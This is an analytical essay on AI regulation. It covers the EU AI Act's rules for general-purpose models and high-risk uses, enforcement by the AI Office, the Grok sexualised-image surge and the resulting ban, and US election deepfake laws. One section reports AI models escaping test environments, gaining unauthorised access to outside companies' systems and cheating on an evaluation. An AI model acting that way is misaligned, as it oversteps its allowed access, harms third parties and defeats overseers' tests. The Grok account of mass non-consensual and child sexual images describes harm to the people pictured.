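In April 2021, three years before Colorado passed its AI Act, the European Commission proposed EU-wide rules for many of the same decisions. The proposal sorted AI systems by risk. It would have banned a few uses, imposed detailed duties on "high-risk" systems, and required little more than disclosure for chatbots and deepfakes. A system would have counted as high-risk if it was a safety component of a product that EU law already regulated, such as a lift or a medical device, or if its use was on a list that included recruitment, exam marking and credit scoring.

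The classification depended heavily on a system's intended purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) quote the Act's definition, "the use for which that system is intended by the provider", which covers uses described in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. This comes from product safety law, where a manufacturer declares what a machine is for and shows that it is safe for that purpose. The approach suits a program that sorts CVs, because its maker can test it for that one job.

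In 2021, OpenAI was already offering its language model GPT-3 to outside software companies, and GPT-3 had no single purpose. On a narrow reading, the proposed AI Act did not cover the model, because OpenAI did not intend it for any of the uses listed as high-risk. A firm that turned GPT-3 into a recruitment tool would then have had to meet all the requirements without being able to inspect the model. On a broad reading, GPT-3 was high-risk for every listed use at once, and OpenAI would have had to test it for exam marking, border control and lending.

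### How models entered the text

A November 2021 draft from the Council, which represents the member states' governments, would have exempted a company that only offered a general-purpose system. The position the Council adopted in December 2022 would instead have applied high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers might put to a high-risk use, once the Commission had decided how to adapt those requirements. A provider could have avoided these requirements by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, provided it did so in good faith.

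Engler (2022), then at Brookings, criticised the Council's drafts in *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move*, published twenty days before ChatGPT appeared. Engler pointed out that the same language model might search legal documents, write advertisements or grade essays, and that good general design could not guarantee fairness in each of these uses. The drafts would also have regulated models used only for trivial tasks, such as recommending clothes.

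Engler wanted duties to apply when a model was put to a high-risk use. A developer selling its model for hiring, medicine, education or finance would have to hand over the model itself, along with documentation of its data and training. The customer could then test the model without limit, search it for weaknesses or remove parts of it, which is difficult or impossible through a paid API. Because the customer would have all the information, it could also take on all the legal responsibility, and legislators would not need to define a general-purpose model.

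This would have solved much of the problem of knowledge scattered along the supply chain, but it fits poorly with the final Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to protect them against theft. Sending copies to every recruitment start-up would make that much harder, and many customers could not run such a large model on their own machines anyway. Engler also conceded that the plan did nothing about fake pornography or disinformation and would probably make both mildly worse.

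The European Parliament preferred duties that did not depend on use. Its position of June 2023, adopted about six months after ChatGPT's release, covered "foundation models", meaning models that are trained on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. Their developers would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, check their training data, write technical documentation and register the models in an EU database. Developers of generative models would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

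In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules on foundation models. They proposed that developers follow codes of conduct and publish standard descriptions of their models, with no penalties at first. They argued, much like Perault, that the risks lie in applications of AI and not in the technology. France and Germany also had an industrial interest, since Mistral and Aleph Alpha hoped to compete with American laboratories. But the argument did not depend on that interest, and Engler, who did not share it, had reached a similar view of the Council's drafts.

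Negotiators for Parliament and the Council settled the dispute in December 2023. Developers of all general-purpose models would have fairly light duties, and developers of a small group of very capable models would have heavier ones. Parliament got binding rules backed by fines, while the three governments got a narrow limit on which models faced the heavier duties and a code of practice, written with the industry's participation, that developers could use to show compliance. The European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* counts the chapter on models among the changes that the two institutions made to the Commission's proposal. The chapter added duties that depend on the model itself, while most of the proposal's rules on uses stayed in place.

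### Four groups of duties

The final Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It has four main groups of duties, apart from its disclosure rules for chatbots and synthetic media.

| Group | Trigger | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | A use, sometimes in a particular setting | Do not sell a system for that use or use it that way | February 2025; December 2026 for the new ban on nudification tools |
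| High-risk systems | A listed intended use, or a role as a safety component | Manage risks, check data, document the system, allow human oversight and assess the system before sale | December 2027 for listed uses; August 2028 for products |
| All general-purpose models | The model's generality | Document the model, inform firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training content | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
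| Systemic-risk models | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 FLOP of training compute | Evaluate the model, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the model | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples of systemic risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over AI, and threats to fundamental rights. Most of these could arise from many uses of a model, or without any use that its developer approved.

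The Act distinguishes a model from a system. A model becomes part of a system when someone adds, for example, a user interface. OpenAI therefore provides both a model and a system built on it, ChatGPT, and has duties for each. The rules for models and the rules for systems can both apply to one product, so a regulator does not have to choose between them.

### Who is responsible for a hiring tool?

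Suppose a start-up builds a recruitment tool on another company's model. The start-up is the provider of a high-risk system, so it must manage the tool's risks and assess it before sale. The model's developer must tell the start-up about the model's capabilities and limitations. This is a modest version of what Engler wanted, because the developer has to share information but not the model itself. If the information is inadequate, the start-up can complain through a channel for such firms at the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model developers.

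A general assistant is harder to classify, because employers can use it for recruitment even if nobody built it as a recruitment tool. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, an assistant is high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, because those uses then count as part of its intended purpose. Excluding such uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or advertising promote them.

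This reading addresses an obvious weakness in rules based on intended purpose. Under BSA's proposal in the United States, a developer could have stayed outside the rules as long as it did not intend its product for important decisions. In the EU, a vague description would count against the developer, which gives it good reason either to exclude recruitment clearly or to accept the duties that come with it. However, the guidelines are still a draft, and even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

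If the developer does exclude recruitment, the duties may pass to its customer. Anyone who changes the intended purpose of a system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of its provider. The architecture practice that ranked 200 applicants in Denver could be subject to this rule if it were in Dublin. It would then need a risk management system, technical documentation and an assessment before use for an assistant it did not make. The developer would not have to give the practice its documentation if it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

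It is unclear whether a manager who pastes CVs into an assistant and types an instruction has changed the assistant's intended purpose in this sense. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how responsibility moves from one party to another. The answer matters a lot to small employers, because an employer that deploys a high-risk system has much lighter duties than the system's provider. But if the employer counts only as a deployer, nobody would have the provider's duties for that use.

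Supervision is also divided. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), which amended the Act, generally makes the AI Office responsible for supervising a system if the same corporate group made both the system and the model inside it. National authorities supervise most other systems, including the start-up's recruitment tool. If that tool marked down people with career gaps, one authority would examine the tool and another the model, and neither might know at first where the fault lay.

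For ChatGPT, the AI Office would deal with OpenAI, and national authorities would deal with employers. Under the amendment, officials are also to start from the risk assessments and audits required by the Digital Services Act when a system counts as a very large search engine, as ChatGPT has since August. Those assessments concern risks to society, so they may be of little use in judging how well the assistant ranks architects.

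The amendment makes it easier to test for bias. A firm that wants to know whether its tool disadvantages an ethnic group may need data on people's ethnicity, which EU privacy law protects strictly. The Act originally let providers of high-risk systems process such data in exceptional cases. The amendment extended this permission to model developers and to deployers. A developer can now look for bias in its model before dozens of firms build the model into their products.

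### Emotion recognition with a general assistant

In his Hyperdimensional post about GPT-4o guessing a researcher's mood, Dean Ball first wrote that the capability was illegal under EU law "depending on the location and context". A few paragraphs later, he described GPT-4o's ability to infer emotions as illegal under the EU's regime, without that qualification.

Only the first statement is accurate. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, explains that the law generally permits emotion recognition outside workplaces and educational institutions but treats it as high-risk. The legal consequences of using the same capability therefore depend on who uses it and where.

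- Someone at home who asks the assistant to read her own face breaks no rule in the Act. The duties on deployers exclude personal, non-professional use.
- A shop that reads customers' faces to choose advertisements for them must put up a clear notice. Yicai gives this example of a disclosure duty that began on 2 August 2026. The high-risk duties will follow in December 2027.
- An employer that uses the same assistant to judge whether staff look bored in meetings has been breaking the law since February 2025.

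Whether the ban applies also depends on the type of data. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that works from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines on banned practices apply that limit to the ban. An employer could therefore ask a general model to judge an employee's mood from her emails without breaching the ban, but not from her voice. If the model handles text, sound and video, the employer can move from the lawful use to the unlawful one just by attaching a different file.

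OpenAI does not appear to break the ban merely by selling a model that can do this. The ban on putting a system into service covers doing so "for this specific purpose", and OpenAI offers GPT-4o for many purposes. The Commission expects providers of general systems to build in safeguards against foreseeable banned uses. But an assistant usually cannot distinguish a user's friend from a user's employee on a screen, so much of the responsibility has to rest with the employer.

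Ball's broader complaint was that legislators who regulate uses have to worry about every potential use of a general technology. That fairly describes the work, but legislators had anticipated this use, and it still fit their definition when a general model arrived. That leaves Ball's objection to treating software differently from a person who reads a face. Supporters of the ban reply that the science is unreliable and that an employee cannot easily refuse her employer. Software that scores everyone's expression all day is also doing something rather different from a manager who notices that someone looks unhappy.

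General models make the most difference to enforcement. An inspector can ask a company that sells emotion-reading cameras to offices to show its product and customer list, but an employer that uses a general assistant for the same purpose may leave no trace outside its own chat history.

### Why the high-risk duties slipped

The duties for listed high-risk uses were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, and Parliament approved the amendment in a final vote of 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act: EP approves simplification measures*, 2026). Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the amendment came into force on 27 July, six days before the original date. The amendment moved the duties for listed uses to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August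 2028.

Late technical standards were one cause. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, for example, but relies on standards to specify how a company can show this. A company that follows an official "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to comply. In May 2023, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write these standards. They missed a deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025. The European Parliament reports that by October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

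National governments were late as well. They had until August 2025 to set up a single contact point for supervision, but only eight member states had notified the Commission of one by March 2026, according to Yicai. The Commission's own guidelines on classifying high-risk systems were due in February 2026 and appeared in May, as a draft (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*). With two months left, companies had few standards, uncertain guidance and, in many countries, no clear authority to ask.

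The delay drew criticism from opposite sides. In September 2025, 31 non-governmental organisations urged the Commission to keep to the timetable (Agence Europe, *NGOs and civil society urge European Commission not to postpone implementation*). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the high-risk rules demand too much and criticises the amendment for delaying them without fixing them. The critics disagree about what the rules should require, but both positions are consistent with the view that a new date does not by itself make the duties easier to meet.

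Delaying the rules may also reduce the number of systems they ever cover. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, though systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if unchanged. A recruitment tool that goes on sale in 2027 could be exempt, but replacing the general model inside it would probably count as a significant change and end the exemption. Firms might therefore keep an outdated model in a hiring tool to avoid the duties, which would be bad for applicants.

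The Commission's powers over model developers, by contrast, took effect on schedule on 2 August 2026. For several reasons, this timing alone is weak evidence that rules on models have proved more workable than rules on uses.

The bans are application rules, and they took effect in February 2025, before any of the duties on models. A ban on inferring employees' emotions needs no technical standard, because an employer can comply by not doing it. The amendment postponed a different kind of application rule, which requires companies to test and document a product before selling it. The fact that the bans were not delayed suggests that regulating uses was not itself the obstacle.

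Models had no harmonised standards either, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. Model developers could follow the code of practice in the meantime, but companies with high-risk systems had no finished equivalent. The Act let the Commission adopt substitute specifications for high-risk systems, but the amendment lists those among the things that were late. Some of the difference therefore came from how officials prepared for each set of duties.

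The high-risk duties will apply to recruiters, banks, schools and equipment makers under authorities in 27 countries, while the model duties apply to a few dozen developers under one office. The small number of developers makes the model rules easier to administer and supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's point about how few companies build frontier systems. But the model rules' earlier start is of limited value to people they do not protect. A duty to assess the risk of a cyberattack does little for a job applicant in Lyon whom a general assistant ranked last. Until December 2027 she must rely mainly on privacy and discrimination law.

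### The Code of Practice and the first requests

The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission reports that most of the relevant developers of advanced models have signed it, although Meta refused in 2025 and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Developers that do not sign have to show compliance another way.

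Signatories to the code commit to reassess risks after serious incidents, report those incidents, and add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. These commitments add detail to short phrases in the Act such as "assess and mitigate". A developer may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but it has less legal force than a harmonised standard because following it creates no presumption that the developer complies. The 2026 amendment also removed the Commission's power to approve the code through a formal legal act.

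For the first year of the duties, from August 2025, the AI Office could only hold talks with developers. The European Commission still calls these talks its "first tool of choice". Since August 2026, the Office can also demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A recall would probably threaten the largest developers more than a fine would.

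The office used its new powers within weeks, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative and reads the requests as a sign that the office now expects developers to be ready. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The questions covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release, and developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions. Such requests are a preliminary step before any formal investigation, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new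 AI powers* (2026).

A series of accidents had made the questions urgent. In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September, Google disclosed that one of its Gemini models had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test. No list of high-risk uses would have covered these events, because nobody had put the models to such a use.

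On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore". He added that officials could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He also described the Act as fully enforced, which was true of the powers over models but not of the high-risk duties that Parliament had voted in June to postpone.

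Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was looking into the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarizing that report, says the AI Office had sent both companies questions because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. In November the Commission asked for more information. Its questions, listed in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), covered the number of incidents, their effects in the EU, the companies' changes to their safety practices, and reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

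This is real supervision, but so far it has consisted of questions. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a report the Act required after an incident in May, when its models escaped testing and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Soares (2026) mentions no penalty for this lapse in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. An open letter that Uuk summarises asked EU leaders in November to follow up the requests with model evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. It also warned that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs its own way to check claims about computing power and test results.

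Checking such claims requires staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported in July that the unit with the new powers had 36 staff, about one for each of the 30 companies that received a request in August. A panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser support the office. The amendment also calls on the Commission to provide enough permanent specialists, subject to the EU's budget. A 36-person unit can read the companies' answers, but independently testing the models of even a few large laboratories would be much more work.

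### Models that stay inside the company

OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident found that a research model available only inside the company had "the broadest confirmed role". Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, uses the finding to ask whether the AI Act covers models that developers use internally and never release. Andrš argues that it may, and that companies cannot assume these models are exempt. The question is becoming more important as laboratories use their own models to develop the next ones.

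The case against coverage begins with the Act's design. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that it is product legislation, built around "placing on the market" and "putting into service". The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A model that never reaches the market might therefore seem to be excluded permanently.

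The Commission takes a wider view. It told Soares that the duties on systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. The Act's notification duty supports this, because a developer must inform the Commission once it knows that a model in development will be in the top group, which can be well before release. The Commission's reading seems persuasive for a model that the developer later sells, because a risk assessment ought to find dangerous behaviour that appears in testing.

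The Act is harder to apply to a model that the developer never sells. One of its recitals exempts a developer's own model if it is used purely for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others, and if people's rights are unaffected. This implies that the Act covers some internal use. A model that writes most of the code for a commercial assistant, or generates its training data, is arguably essential to that product, while a model used only in experiments probably isn't. But when an experimental model breaks into another company's systems, it may affect the rights of people whose data are stored there, which would weaken the developer's claim to the exemption.

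OpenAI's flagship model Sol was also involved in the Hugging Face incident, so the AI Office may be able to pursue its questions without deciding whether the Act covers the research model. That decision would matter more if a future accident involved only an unreleased model. The EU's approach is still broader than China's generative AI measures, which apply only to services for the public.

If the Act covers unreleased models, some of its strongest remedies would still work poorly on them. The Commission cannot recall a model that nobody outside the company has. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, adds that a developer can announce that it has shut one model down and carry on with another. He suggests that regulators specify what they could require after an incident, such as cutting off a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the problem. Such an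 order would also work on an unreleased model.

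## Grok's sexualised images and the laws on synthetic media

The 2026 amendment that postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties also added to the Act's list of banned practices. Since 2 December, the Act has banned AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban came after Grok, xAI's general assistant, produced sexualised images of real people on an enormous scale around New Year.

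Apps that undress people in photographs have existed since about 2019, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. Legislators can define such an app by its only purpose. Grok also answers questions and writes text, so a ban limited to purpose-built apps would probably not have covered it.

### The surge on X

Grok has a public account on X, which xAI owns. Users could ask the account to alter a photograph, and it posted the result publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that interest rose sharply on 31 December 2025, when Elon Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. The account posted more than 4.4 million images between then and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. Many users had asked it to remove clothing from pictures of women and children.

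Conger and colleagues estimate that at least 1.8 million of the images were sexualised pictures of women. They analysed 525,000 images from the first week of January, using one AI model to find women and another to judge whether an image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit group, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images posted between 29 December and 8 January. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, it classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, which suggests about three million overall.

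The group's figure is higher partly because it also includes men and children. The group counted images of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, and neither analysis shows whether the people pictured had consented. It found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and extrapolated to a total of about 23,000. Sampling error alone could make that estimate roughly a fifth too high or too low. Vergnolle describes all 23,000 as child sexual abuse material, although some may not meet the narrower legal definition. Even the lower estimate for women far exceeds the 43,000 videos that one of the largest dedicated deepfake forums hosted at its peak in 2023.

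X first held users responsible. A spokesperson quoted by TechSpot warned that people prompting Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people uploading it. On 8 January X limited image creation to paying users, though The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reports that others could still edit pictures. On 14 January X stopped the Grok account from putting real people in revealing clothing, whether or not the user paid. It also promised that Grok would refuse such requests wherever the resulting images were illegal.

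By 22 January the account was ignoring most requests for bikini images but still produced images of leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's separate app and website still let people make sexual content in private. Within about two weeks, and before any investigation had reached a decision, the company had reduced the number of sexualised images posted publicly by changing what its assistant would do. Publicity, the threat of penalties and the first official demands all came at once, so it is hard to say which mattered most. The company's promise to refuse requests in places where the images were illegal does suggest that national laws influenced the safeguards.

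### What platform law could reach

Grok was easier to classify than ChatGPT had been, because the images appeared in public posts on a very large platform. The Digital Services Act required X to assess risks to children and fundamental rights. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X should have assessed every variant of Grok, because each is either part of X's service or a related system.

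The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January, less than four weeks after the surge began, and had not decided the case by early December. It has fined X €120 million, but for breaching transparency rules. Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government is joining the effort to overturn that fine.

The AI Act's duties for model developers applied to xAI, but the AI Office could not enforce them until seven months after the surge. The Act's list of banned practices did not help either. In May the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) identified systems that generate such images as a potential gap in that list.

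Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. The Online Safety Act covers services on which users share content with one another, search services, and services that publish pornography. Ofcom can therefore examine whether X did enough to assess the risk and remove illegal images quickly. The Act generally does not apply when the standalone Grok app makes an image for one person without searching the web. The exception is a pornographic image, for which the provider must use age checks to keep children out. Ofcom concluded that it could not investigate the app for creating illegal images.

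Ofcom's investigation into X has been slow, and in October, nine months after opening it, the regulator was still publishing updates. Britain's data protection regulator used a more general law to investigate the developer sooner. On 3 February it opened its own investigation into both X and xAI, covering how they had developed Grok, whether they had used personal data lawfully, and what safeguards they had built. Data protection law applies whether or not Grok counts as a platform, because a photograph of an identifiable person is personal data.

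### Offences, removal requests and blocks

Sharing an intimate image without consent was already a crime in Britain, even if AI had made the image. Since 6 February 2026 it has also been a crime to create such an image or ask someone else to create it. This conduct rule places responsibility on the person who typed the request. It applies equally to images made with Grok, a dedicated undressing app or ordinary photo-editing software. However, the police have to identify each user, who may be anonymous or abroad, and a prosecution does not stop the assistant from accepting the next request. The new offence also cannot apply to images people requested during the surge.

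The Take It Down Act, which became US law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of others without their consent, including realistic AI-made ones. It also requires platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty. But platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up the removal process, so women whose pictures appeared in January 2026 could not yet rely on it. The Act does not require AI developers to prevent such images. The criminal ban is also harder to apply to Grok's images, because a user requested each one but xAI's own account posted it.

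Indonesia and Malaysia announced blocks on Grok in January, according to Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says*, and Malaysia restored access later that month after X added safeguards. India's technology ministry instead sent X a formal notice demanding that it remove obscene material and report on its compliance, according to Zeale. A block is quick and puts pressure directly on the company, but it cuts off everyone who was using Grok for something harmless.

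Ofcom can block a service only by going to court and meeting a high legal threshold. In October its online safety director told a House of Lords committee that this process does not allow "particularly speedy action". In a letter (Griffiths, 2026, in *Online Safety Act*), he suggested giving Ofcom a new power to order urgent interim measures. Such a power might have let Ofcom require X to suspend image editing while leaving the rest of Grok available, though it would have applied only to services that the Act regulates.

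| Law or authority | Who it reached | First step | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Platform | Investigation opened on 26 January | No decision |
| EU AI Act, model duties | Developer | No enforcement powers until August | Legislators had added a separate ban |
| UK Online Safety Act | Platform, but not image-making in the standalone app | Investigation opened on 12 January | Ofcom had published another update in October |
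| UK offence of creating or requesting images | User | In force from 6 February | Covers only later conduct |
| US Take It Down Act | Publisher, and the platform after a request | Crime already in force; removal duty from 19 May | No duty on developers to prevent images |
| Malaysian regulator | The assistant | Block in January | Access restored the same month |

### What the EU ban covers

EU negotiators agreed on the ban in May, about 18 weeks after the surge began. The final text, published as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), covers general assistants as well as purpose-built tools. A company may not place a system on the EU market if making the prohibited material is its intended purpose. A system without that purpose is also banned if it meets both of these conditions:

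- its design or capabilities make such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification;
- it lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent that outcome and correct misuse that the provider observes or hears about.

The ban could therefore have applied to Grok if it had been in force in January, even though xAI offers Grok for almost any use. It would also have covered the standalone app, which Ofcom could not investigate for creating illegal images. The recitals list possible safeguards, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, and detecting abuse. They also clarify that providers may still develop the technical ability to edit images. The ban applies to AI systems, not to models as such, but a provider may have to retrain a system's model to comply.

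A business that uses an AI system breaks the ban only if it uses the system to make the prohibited material. An advertising agency, for example, can lawfully edit product photographs with an assistant that has poor safeguards, even though the assistant's provider may be breaking the law. The AI Act's duties on deployers exclude personal use, so they would not cover most of the people who sent requests to Grok. Those people are subject instead to national criminal law, and a 2024 directive gives EU countries until June 2027 to make sharing such sexualised images a crime.

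For adults, the definition of intimate material covers only realistic depictions of an identifiable person's genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks or exposed female breasts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity. It excludes partial nudity that reveals none of these, so many of the bikini pictures that Grok posted would fall outside the ban, even though they were a large part of what people complained about. Neither estimate of the number of sexualised images shows how many the ban would have prohibited.

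The ban on material involving children relies on a definition in an older EU directive, which centres on sexually explicit conduct and sexual organs. Some of the 23,000 images would probably fall outside that definition too. A risk assessment under the Digital Services Act is not limited by it and can cover humiliation and harassment that no specific rule prohibits.

### Who decides whether safeguards are adequate?

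The new ban is harder to obey than the ban on inferring employees' emotions. A provider that keeps image editing in its general assistant needs to know how well its filter must work. The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while a recital accepts safeguards that match the state of the art and "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. A filter that stops 99.9% of attempts might satisfy the recital and still let through thousands of images if people make millions of attempts.

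The Commission has drafted guidelines and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). The ban therefore began before providers had final guidance, and a similar problem helped to delay the high-risk duties. The lack of final guidance matters less for an app that advertises its ability to undress people, because no question about safeguards arises. For a general assistant, that question may determine whether the product is lawful or banned.

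Open-source systems are even harder to regulate, because a developer cannot monitor or switch off a copy running on someone else's computer. AlgorithmWatch (2026) argued in April that the ban should cover only systems whose providers neither build adequate safeguards nor respond to misuse, and warned of side effects on open-source AI. The final text largely follows that approach and takes into account how a provider distributes its system. If a user has to make significant technical changes to remove the safeguards, the original provider is probably not responsible for the result, but the person who then sells the altered version as an undressing app is.

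Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of annual turnover. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, describes national market surveillance authorities as the main enforcers, which is true for most undressing apps. But the AI Office supervises Grok, because xAI makes both the model and the assistant. Officials are to start from X's own risk assessments, which left Grok out. The office can still investigate, and will probably need to.

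The Commission has also asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep undressing apps from spreading on their platforms, according to Euronews' *EU ban on sexualised AI deepfakes takes effect* (2026). Going through the platforms is a sensible way to reach small developers outside the EU, who may ignore a fine but need an app store or advertisements to find customers. It works less well against a general assistant, because app stores have many good reasons to carry one.

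### Why a label would not have helped

The AI Act also requires providers of generative systems to mark their output in a form that software can detect. This duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems, while systems already on the market had until 2 December, the day the ban took effect. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, except when the use is personal. The Commission encourages industry to write codes of practice on marking and labelling content, and under the amendment it can set common rules itself if it finds a code inadequate.

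A label can prevent deception, for example by stopping viewers from believing a fake video of a politician accepting a bribe. People who saw Grok's images usually knew they were synthetic, because the assistant's own account posted them, often directly below a request to make them. The women pictured still lost control over how strangers saw their bodies. A label does not restore that control, and labelled images can circulate just as widely.

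Marks could still help a platform find copies of a harmful image, or help an investigator identify the system that made it. China's labelling measures support this by requiring platforms to check uploaded files for hidden marks. But a screenshot of a picture does not keep the information stored in the original file. Even a perfect mark would only make it easier to respond to an image that the assistant should have refused to create.

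### California's election deepfake laws

Rules against specific kinds of harmful content can also conflict with free speech. In September 2024 California passed two laws on election deepfakes. AB 2839 barred people from distributing materially deceptive election content close to an election if it was likely to harm a candidate or undermine confidence in the result. AB 2655 required large platforms to block or label such content. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody campaign ad imitating Kamala Harris's voice, challenged both laws, and X joined the challenge to AB 2655.

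Judge John Mendez suspended most of AB 2839 in October 2024, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". The law allowed parody only with a label, which would have filled the screen in Kohls's video because of its required size. Mendez thought that people could answer false political speech with more speech, a less restrictive remedy than a ban. In August 2025 he struck the law down under the First Amendment. He also struck down AB 2655, finding that a federal statute overrode it. That statute, Section 230, protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

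Only one of these rulings is therefore direct evidence that a narrow content rule can fail on free-speech grounds. That evidence is strong for political speech, which American courts protect most and where someone has to decide what is deceptive and what is satire. A sexual image of a private person raises a different issue, because responding with more speech does not protect her privacy. The Take It Down Act's definition is also more concrete than "materially deceptive". Even so, a law covering every unflattering or suggestive picture of a real person would face much the same objection as AB 2839 did.

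The EU's drafters tried to address this concern in the text, which justifies the ban's interference with freedom of expression on the grounds that it covers only realistic images of identifiable people who have not consented. Those limits make the ban easier to defend, but they also exclude many bikini pictures. A broader definition would protect more of the people whom Grok's users targeted, but it would also give a court more artistic and satirical images to worry about.

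### Naming the harm and fixing the assistant

A ban on a named harm has several advantages. Legislators took only months to agree on one, while the Act's duties for hiring tools will begin more than six years after the Commission proposed them. Victims and app stores can understand the ban, and nobody has to show that an undressing app poses a systemic risk to society. Michael McNamara, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the ban, said it stops the harm "at source". Before the ban, a victim usually had to find the image and then seek a remedy.

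Vergnolle questions whether the EU needed another provision when it had not yet enforced the Digital Services Act. She notes that Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025, and argues that xAI removed safeguards or never built them, for the sake of speed, "edginess" and market value. Child sexual abuse material was already illegal, so on this account the problem was not a missing rule. Vigorous enforcement against X might have done more to change its incentives than a ban that began eleven months later, and could also have dealt with the bikini pictures.

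Her argument is weaker for services that are not attached to a large platform. The risk assessment duty does not apply to a small undressing app, or to a general assistant with too few users for designation. A criminal offence can expose their customers to punishment but does not require the provider to install a filter. The ban fills that gap and has no compute threshold, which is useful because an image generator can cause this harm even if it is far less capable than the most advanced models.

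The ban is an application rule because it names a particular output. Drafters could write it this way because they knew which output they wanted to prevent. For a general assistant, however, compliance depends on how the provider trains the model, filters requests and responds to abuse. If the assistant causes a harm that nobody has listed, the ban will not require the provider to act, even if the same filters and safety team could have prevented it.

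## Training compute as the trigger for regulation

Lawmakers in the United States, Europe and South Korea chose training compute as the way to pick out models that deserved attention for dangers no one could list in advance. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

A model above the compute threshold is covered whether people use it to rank job applicants or to write poems, so this trigger avoids the trouble that application rules have when one model does many jobs. However, the number of operations used in training may not identify the models that lawmakers are worried about.

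### Why compute?

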